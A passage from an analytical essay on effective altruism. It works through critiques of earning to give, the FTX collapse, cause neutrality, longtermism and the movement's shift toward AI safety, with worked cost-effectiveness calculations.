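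By 2015 MacAskill and 80,000 Hours had retreated from this because they had found the counterfactual harder to judge than they first thought. Srinivasan reports that there is good economic reason to believe that a person who goes into banking increases the number of bankers. Todd's reasoning about doctors implies the same. If each new recruit adds 0.4 or 0.6 of a worker to a harmful industry, about half the harm a recruit does would not have happened otherwise. MacAskill stopped recommending the parts of banking that leave taxpayers with hidden risks or sell products no informed customer would want. 80,000 Hours suggested quantitative trading, consulting and technology start-ups instead. In 2017 it advised against careers that do significant direct harm, even where donations seem to outweigh it, because such harm is easy to miss or underestimate.

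Srinivasan thinks the retreat misses the point. A person should stay with a grieving friend, she argues, because the friend is in distress, not because the person has already done enough good elsewhere that week. Likewise, a person should refuse to sell bad mortgages because "it's your life, and it matters, morally speaking, what you do with it". This objection would apply even if someone else were certain to take the job, so better estimates of replaceability cannot answer it. The objection is persuasive about jobs that involve cheating people, but weaker against a dull, honest job taken for the salary. Applied strictly, it would have required Schindler to close his factory.

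### Expected value and a career in Parliament

MacAskill also considered careers that offer a small chance of a large influence. He advised an Oxford student of philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) who was considering a career in politics. About one in thirty politically ambitious PPE students had become an MP. He put the expected value of her attempt at £8 million, which implies that success would be worth thirty times as much, or £240 million of influence over public money. Although she would probably never win a seat, this made politics competitive with her other options.

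A similar calculation, which Christiano (2014) made for 80,000 Hours in *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, shows where such numbers come from. It starts with the British government's annual budget:

£720 billion × 1/6 × 1/50 × 1/8 × 1/2 = £150 million

Policy determines half of spending, and MPs and ministers have an eighth of the influence on policy. PPE graduates hold about a sixth of that influence, and a capable, ambitious student can expect about a fiftieth of her cohort's share. Christiano then divides the result by between 2 and 20, because politicians struggle to direct money to exactly what they want. That leaves £7.5 million to £75 million, with MacAskill's £8 million near the bottom of the range.

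The first two fractions rest partly on counts of politicians and students, but the others are mostly guesses. The figure of one-eighth comes from three successive judgements of "about half", and if each were a third, the estimate would fall by 70 per cent. Christiano admits that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

How the student used her influence would matter at least as much as her chance of getting it. In his first version, Lewis assumes that the National Health Service will pay roughly £25,000 for one more QALY. At that rate, £8 million buys 320 QALYs, or about 11 lives by his conversion. If she moved the same sum, about $12.8 million at the 2013 exchange rate, into bed nets through the aid budget, it would save about 2,300 lives at $5,500 each.

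Srinivasan doubts that this method can handle larger political aims. She asks for the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, which would require estimating the probability and value of a world unrecognisably different from this one. As the numbers get more uncertain, she argues, people fall back on common sense, and effective altruism has less to add. She also thinks the method takes everyone else's behaviour as given, so it overlooks what people could change by acting together.

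Defenders reply that a revolution can be judged by the same rule as a bed net, by multiplying the value of the new system by your chance of bringing it about and comparing the result with your next best option. Many have considered systemic causes and judged them harder to advance than others, and they point to the poor record of attempts to redesign whole societies. Srinivasan herself grants that nothing in effective altruism rules out radical politics. She notes that Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx while Marx wrote *Capital*, an example of earning to give.

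The replies work for reforms whose effects people can roughly bound, such as a change in immigration rules, because a crude estimate can still show that one option is far better than another. They do not work for the revolution, because multiplying its value by a small probability gives no guidance when nobody knows whether that value is positive or negative.

### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when MacAskill suggested over lunch that he earn to give. He went to work for the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his pay. In 2019 he founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, intending to donate most of the profits, and by his late twenties he was a billionaire. 80,000 Hours featured him on its website as an example of earning to give.

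Sam Bankman-Fried took expected value further than MacAskill had. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in April 2022, he said that donors should accept much more risk than people who spend money on themselves, because the good done by each extra dollar falls off far more slowly when the money goes to others. A month earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would take it and keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by 22 per cent. The chance that anything survives all ten is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 0.1 per cent.

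FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The day before, the staff of its charitable foundation, the Future Fund, had resigned over "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of his businesses. MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to the fund, signed the letter. At the trial in New York in 2023, prosecutors showed that Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars of customers' deposits to pay the debts of his trading firm, Alameda Research, and to fund investments, property and political donations. The jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, finding that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. (The bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to repay most customers what their holdings had been worth in November 2022.)

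Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, gave the testimony most damaging to earning to give. She said that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing were justified. Critics see the fraud as a natural result of earning to give, because if the purpose of a job is the money it lets you give away, more money is always better and every rule is just another thing to weigh against it. The columnist David Brooks had warned in 2013 that people who take such jobs may gradually lose the values that led them there. After the collapse, Kenan Malik, another columnist, wrote that replaceability could excuse Bankman-Fried as well, since he at least gave more to charity than another scammer would have.

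Malik's version does not quite work, because replaceability applies to a vacancy that somebody else would fill, and nobody else would have stolen from FTX's customers if its founder had not. The defenders can also point out that the published advice had ruled out harmful careers years earlier. MacAskill said in November 2022 that the movement had long stressed honesty and respect for ordinary moral rules, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had not listened.

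Ellison's testimony supports both sides, because it shows that Bankman-Fried knew the rules and used a moral theory to dismiss them. The defence describes the advice accurately, but the advice had a gap. It covered which careers to avoid, and running an exchange was not among them. He needed a limit on what he could do once he was in the job, and judging a career by the money it yields gives little help in setting one. One case cannot show that earning to give makes people dishonest, but this one shows how much damage a single donor can do when a movement admires him for his wealth.

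### Earning to give in 2026

80,000 Hours revised some of its advice after the collapse, adding more warnings about the harm ambitious plans can do. It still treats earning to give as one good route among several, best for people unusually well suited to highly paid work, though its own focus has moved to AI. In *Making your 80000 hours count* (2026), a Hoover Institution interview about his new careers book, Todd still says that doctors have less impact than people tend to think.

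The value of one more donor depends on how much others are giving, just as the value of one more doctor depends on how many there are. The loss of Bankman-Fried's money made other donors more useful, but giving by large funders is now making them less so. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that the foundation Good Ventures and its partner Coefficient Giving would provide $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028, and he expects other philanthropists to give more too.

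GiveWell's threshold for funding a programme has already fallen from about 10 times its benchmark in 2025 to 6 times. It rated the Congo grant at 16 times the benchmark, at $4,100 per death prevented. A programme that did the same kind of good but only just met the threshold would cost about $11,000 per death prevented. If the big funders pay for the best programmes anyway, the cost of preventing a death with an extra donation is closer to $11,000. The book's financier would then save about 180 people over forty years. That is still around a hundred times what Lewis expects of a British doctor's clinical work. But it is well below the 300 lives saved by a doctor in a very poor country, before allowing for whoever else would have taken that post.

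## Cause neutrality, from a fistula hospital to the risks of AI

Anyone who takes MacAskill's advice on charities and careers still has to decide which problem to work on. His answer is cause neutrality, which means choosing a problem by how much good you can do there rather than by personal attachment. MacAskill had visited the Hamlin Fistula Hospital in Addis Ababa, which treats obstetric fistula, an injury from long obstructed labour that leaves a hole between the vagina and the bladder or rectum. Women with fistulas leak urine or faeces constantly, and their families and neighbours often shun them. He hugged some of the patients, and they thanked him for coming. He later applied cause neutrality to his own giving and decided not to donate to the Fistula Foundation, the hospital's main charitable supporter.

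In a passage Srinivasan quotes, MacAskill argues that giving to the fistula hospital rather than to charities he thought more effective would favour some people "for emotional rather than moral reasons", which would be unfair to the people he could have helped more. He adds that his connection to the hospital was arbitrary, since he would have formed a different one if he had visited some other shelter.

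### Objections to the impartial view

Srinivasan agrees that it was arbitrary which hospital MacAskill visited. But a person's family, friends and neighbours are just as arbitrary, and she thinks such accidents come to matter morally once they are part of someone's life, perhaps even through a brief hug. In her view, MacAskill is trying to judge from what the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe", when people can only act from their own. She also replies to the charge of unfairness that it is unfair to pass over the women he met, since they did nothing to deserve a condition whose treatment costs too much to be worth funding.

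In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2021) rejects the whole method. She argues that talk of doing the "most good" is confused, so charity ratings that rely on it have no authority. In animal advocacy, she says, groups that score badly lose funding, others change their missions to fit the measures, and critics keep quiet for fear of offending donors. She calls effective altruism a case of "moral corruption" because she thinks it succeeds by suiting the institutions that cause some of the harms it addresses.

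Defenders reply that effective altruism can be one project among several in a person's life. Someone can sit with a grieving friend out of friendship and still be impartial with the money she has set aside for strangers. This reply doesn't settle the case of the hospital, where the question is how to spend that money. Srinivasan's first point seems weak here, because a woman with the same injury in a hospital MacAskill never visited needs the operation just as much. Her point about fairness is stronger, because a donor who always buys the cheapest benefit will never help people whose conditions are expensive to treat. The best answer is that any other rule leaves more people without help, and they could also complain of unfairness.

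Crary's claim about the "most good" goes too far if it covers every comparison, since treating five women is plainly better than treating one of them for the same money. It is stronger when applied to comparing a child's life with the suffering of a thousand hens. Her complaint about the power of funders does not depend on the philosophy, and would apply to any donor that dominated a small field.

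### The Fistula Foundation's complaint

Kate Grant, the foundation's chief executive, read the book the week it came out in America and found that it described her charity wrongly. Grant explains in *"Doing Good" Needed to Be Done a Bit Better* (2015) that MacAskill had called the hospital in Addis Ababa the main recipient of the foundation's money, but that the foundation had begun funding treatment around the world in February 2009. Only 15 per cent of the $27 million it had raised since then had gone to the hospital, and none went there in 2014. Nearly 95 per cent of the operations it paid for took place elsewhere. She pointed out that checking the foundation's website would have caught the mistake.

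MacAskill answers on his errata page that he meant the sentence to describe 2009, when he made his decision, and he accepts that readers could take it to mean the present. He adds that his reason was the cost of each operation, not the charity's size or location. The correction is fair, but the original sentence would have misled a reader choosing a charity in 2015.

Later evidence makes the decision itself look less obvious. In 2011 GiveWell could not say with confidence whether the foundation's grants led to extra operations or whether the operations succeeded. By 2017 it thought fistula surgery might be as cost-effective as its priority programmes, according to its *Sources for "Update on our work on Fistula Foundation" blog post*. IDinsight (2017) put the cost of treatment at $1,169 per patient, using data from the foundation's programme in Kenya.

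At that price, the $5,500 that prevents one death with bed nets would treat 4.7 women. Srinivasan uses a conversion of 36.5 QALYs per life, so each treatment would need to be worth

36.5 / 4.7 ≈ 7.8 QALYs

to match the nets. A patient with forty years left would have to gain about 0.2 QALYs a year, half of what the book's scale gives an AIDS patient who starts antiretroviral drugs. That seems plausible for ending lifelong incontinence. But the sum assumes that every operation succeeds and would not have happened without the foundation, and in 2019 GiveWell was still trying to find out whether the foundation increased the number of operations.

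Peter Singer, whose argument about the drowning child inspired the movement, supports the Fistula Foundation and calls its programme cost-effective on the charity's page *We focus on delivering the greatest good*. A cause-neutral donor can therefore still give to fistula surgery, as long as the hug is not the reason.

### How the tenth chapter compares causes

The book's tenth chapter extends the comparison from charities to whole problems. According to a summary by Shortform, a book-summary site, MacAskill judges a problem by its size, by how feasible progress is, and by how much other people overlook it. The movement usually calls these scale, tractability and neglectedness. They can be defined so that they multiply together:

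good per extra dollar = S × T / F

S is the good that solving the whole problem would do. F is what the world already spends on it, so an extra dollar increases spending by a fraction 1 / F. T is the share of the problem solved for each proportional increase in spending.

The chapter's opening comparison is between cancer and malaria. In the updated notes, MacAskill says that cancer causes 8.8 per cent of the world's ill health and malaria 1.9 per cent, with about $168 billion a year going to cancer treatment and $1.07 billion to malaria treatment. If both problems are equally tractable, a dollar for malaria does

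(1.9 / 1.07) / (8.8 / 168) ≈ 34

times as much good. The result depends on what counts as spending. The same notes put all malaria spending, including prevention, at $4.3 billion in 2018, and with that figure the ratio falls to about 8.

The chapter's other causes include poverty, migration, factory farming and climate change. On poverty, the notes compare $4 trillion of American welfare spending, for 74 million people in relative poverty, with $54 billion of aid to low-income countries. About 692 million people worldwide live in extreme poverty, so the figures come to roughly $54,000 and $78 a person. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the $4 trillion includes Social Security, Medicare and education, which mostly serve people who are not poor. The neglect of farm animals is harder to dispute. Charities spend $206 million a year working on factory farming, about a quarter of a cent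 for each animal killed. The problem has also proved tractable. In Making Sense's *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, MacAskill says that companies have kept 92 per cent of their pledges to stop using eggs from caged hens.

The book also considers unlikely disasters. Its updated notes cite a 5 per cent chance that the world warms by more than 5.7°C by 2100 under the highest emissions scenario. None of the notes is about AI, and MacAskill makes his fuller argument about it in later work. He told Harris that the anniversary edition's new foreword answers some objections and looks back on the past ten years.

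### From future people to existential risk

A cause-neutral donor should already ignore where people live. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* argues that it should not matter when they live either. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* illustrates the point with someone who fails to clear up a hazard that injures a child ten years later. It would be absurd to excuse him because the child had not been born at the time.

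Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, adds a claim about how many people could live in the future. In the book's example, humanity stays at its present size for another 500 million years. A population of eight billion people who live for about 80 years has 100 million births a year, which adds up to 5 × 10^16 future people. If their lives count as much as present ones, preventing extinction is worth more than almost anything else a person could do. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

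The step from the injured child to extinction is disputable, because the child exists and gets hurt, while people who never exist cannot lose anything. Someone who thinks an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody can accept every duty to future generations and still deny that 5 × 10^16 missing lives make extinction worse.

Srinivasan gives the argument in its most extreme form. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that 10^52 people could live in the future if humanity settles other star systems and uploads minds to computers. Suppose there is only a 1 per cent chance that he is right, and that a donor can reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10^−20. The expected benefit is

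10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

Srinivasan reports the result as a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people, or 10^20 lives, but her own figures give ten billion times that number.

### Tiny probabilities

She takes this as a reason to distrust the method, since it puts a minuscule chance of stopping a hypothetical disaster ahead of saving people who are alive now. Nobody can tell a probability of 10^−20 from one of 10^−30, yet using the lower figure would reduce the result from 10^30 lives to 10^20. It is also impossible to be sure that such a small effect would lower the risk rather than raise it. With payoffs this large, the method would rank any project that might conceivably help above all those that are certain to.

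The extreme result also depends on Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future people. With 5 × 10^16, the same calculation gives 0.000005 of a life. A donor who does not count on interstellar travel and uploaded minds therefore needs a much better chance of making a difference.

Longtermists who work on AI reply that the risk is not tiny. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that the evidence about AI was radically better than in 2017, because models now did well on tests of machine-learning research, which he regards as the crucial ability. If the risk is substantial, the argument hardly needs future people. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone alive, and a programme removes a thousandth of that risk:

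8 billion × 0.01 × 0.001 = 80,000 lives

Saving that many people with bed nets would cost $440 million.

This is a good answer to only half of the charge that AI safety relies on absurdly small numbers. The 1 per cent is the chance of a disaster, which many people would put higher. The thousandth is the chance that a particular programme averts the disaster, which no trial can measure. The programme might even make a disaster more likely, because work meant to make AI safe can also speed up its development. The estimates for deworming also depended on a discount that GiveWell had to choose, but GiveWell could apply it to the results of a trial.

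### The turn to AI

The change of focus was visible when the book came out. In the summer of 2015 the movement held a three-day conference at Google's headquarters in California. Srinivasan, relying on a report by the journalist Dylan Matthews, writes that existential risk dominated much of the conference and that AI was the risk people most liked to discuss. She notes that technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel were paying for the research, and suspects that the reasoning appealed to Silicon Valley because it made computing the most important work in the world.

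MacAskill and Ord later began calling the view "longtermism". Crary (2023) connects it with a prominent group of effective altruists, many of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By her account, organisations linked to the movement were by then directing over $400 million a year.

80,000 Hours reached AI by repeatedly applying the test for comparing causes. It began with global health, then moved to factory farming, which affects far more beings and gets a thousandth of the funding, and then to future generations, who cannot vote or buy anything. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* explains that it came to rank other existential risks above climate change, which it concluded would do great damage but was unlikely to end civilisation. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, points out that the organisation recommended work on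 pandemics long before COVID-19 and on AI long before ChatGPT. That record weakens Srinivasan's suspicion that the worry about AI was merely flattering, though it doesn't show that the work reduced either risk.

Some of the movement's early sympathisers felt they had lost something. Reviewing *What We Owe the Future*, the blog Earthbound Report (2022) complained that the movement's online forums were "all about AI" when they could have been full of people discussing sanitation and health in poor countries. The movement's vocabulary has since become more modest. Giving What We Can now describes its work in this area as reducing global catastrophic risks, on a page it used to call "Safeguarding the long-term future".

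### MacAskill's third way

By 2025 AI safety was outgrowing the effective altruism movement. In October MacAskill published *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as an expert. He wrote that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. Some people saw effective altruism as a legacy movement that had done its job by noticing AI early, while others wanted to go back to global health and animal welfare.

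MacAskill rejects both views. He wants the movement to help society through the arrival of AGI while continuing its older work. AI safety usually means preventing AI systems from escaping human control or causing catastrophes. His list also includes the character and welfare of AI systems, their legal rights, mass persuasion, coups carried out with AI, and the governance of space. He suggests that about 15 per cent of people in the movement should work mainly on causes outside the established ones for now, rising to 30 per cent or more.

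He argues that the newer causes are more neglected than technical AI safety. He estimates that a technical AI safety researcher at some companies can start on about $1 million a year, including shares, while hardly anyone is training to work on AI-assisted coups. He also thinks students have more time to contribute to the newer causes. A 20-year-old who needs three years to prepare would start contributing to AI safety in 2028, perhaps too late to affect the first powerful systems, but questions about rights and power will remain open after that. He admits that few organisations yet employ people in these areas.

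Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, made the most searching criticism in the comments on the essay. He thinks some of the problems, such as AI welfare and manipulation by AI, may be impossible to solve without halting AI development for decades. He argues that a movement that offers to solve them could do harm, because its members' jobs and status would depend on believing in their own solutions, which would make them less willing to support a pause.

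MacAskill favours slowing AI down too, but he argues that short delays bring most of the benefit. If the value of a delay grows with the logarithm of its length, going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty, and it is much easier to achieve. Wei Dai answers that success may require solving several problems at once. He offers a formula for the chance of solving one problem in a pause of length x:

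f(x) = 1 − 1 / 2^(1 + x/10)

If x is the length of the pause in years, the chance of solving the problem is 50 per cent with no pause, 75 per cent after ten years and 87.5 per cent after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. But if four such problems must all be solved, the chance is f(x)^4, which is 6 per cent with no pause, 32 per cent after ten years and 59 per cent after twenty. The second decade then adds slightly more than the first.

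The formula is only an illustration, and it matters most if a future in which three of the four problems are solved is nearly worthless. MacAskill doubts that "solved" is the right standard and would rather ask how much each effort improves the odds. His approach seems better for someone who cannot count on a long pause. Wei Dai's warning about incentives still applies, but MacAskill could address much of it by saying from the start that some of these problems may not be solved in time.

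Another commenter, whom MacAskill addresses as Nick, objected to judging the movement by its ideas. He pointed to practical successes, including $310 million that GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest grantmaker. MacAskill agreed that these successes mattered but replied that the aim is to do the most good, not just a lot of good, and that movements lose much of their impact when they get stuck on old priorities.

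### Money, people and politics in 2026

Global health still gets most of the money. In the March 2026 Making Sense interview, MacAskill estimated that the movement was sending close to $2 billion a year to effective charities, about 50 per cent more than a year earlier. He also said that giving through GiveWell had saved some 340,000 lives. But much of the effort has moved to AI, including MacAskill's own work and that of 80,000 Hours and many student groups. He denies that he has left effective altruism for AI, because he thinks its principles require his change of work.

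The balance of money may change as well. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill expected hundreds of people whose wealth depends on AI to have billions of dollars between them to give away. Shareholders in companies such as Anthropic could pay for safety research on a scale nobody could have afforded in 2015. They would also stand to lose money from the long pause that Wei Dai thinks may be necessary, so his worry about incentives applies to donors as much as to researchers.

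Politics has become less friendly to the movement. The essay mentions a backlash from the left over its ties to billionaires, from the right over a California AI safety bill, and from the technology industry over the attempt to fire Sam Altman as head of OpenAI. MacAskill concludes that the movement will be controversial whatever it does, and should stop worrying about its image. Hostility to foreign aid does more direct harm. On Making Sense, Harris blamed Musk and his allies for dismantling USAID, the American aid agency, and cited projections of about 14 million deaths over five years. He said that even a tenth of that figure, as a concession to sceptics, would be appalling. MacAskill expected hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths. He granted that much aid fails, but said that even William Easterly, a leading critic of aid, makes an exception for global health.

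By the book's test, the cuts should affect where a donor gives. When a government withdraws from malaria or vaccination, the next dollar there does more good. New billions for AI safety would make the next dollar in that field do less. But the large commitments to GiveWell's programmes counter the effect of the cuts, so it is unclear which cause is now the better choice. A cause-neutral donor who moved from bed nets to AI ten years ago has reason to redo the comparison.
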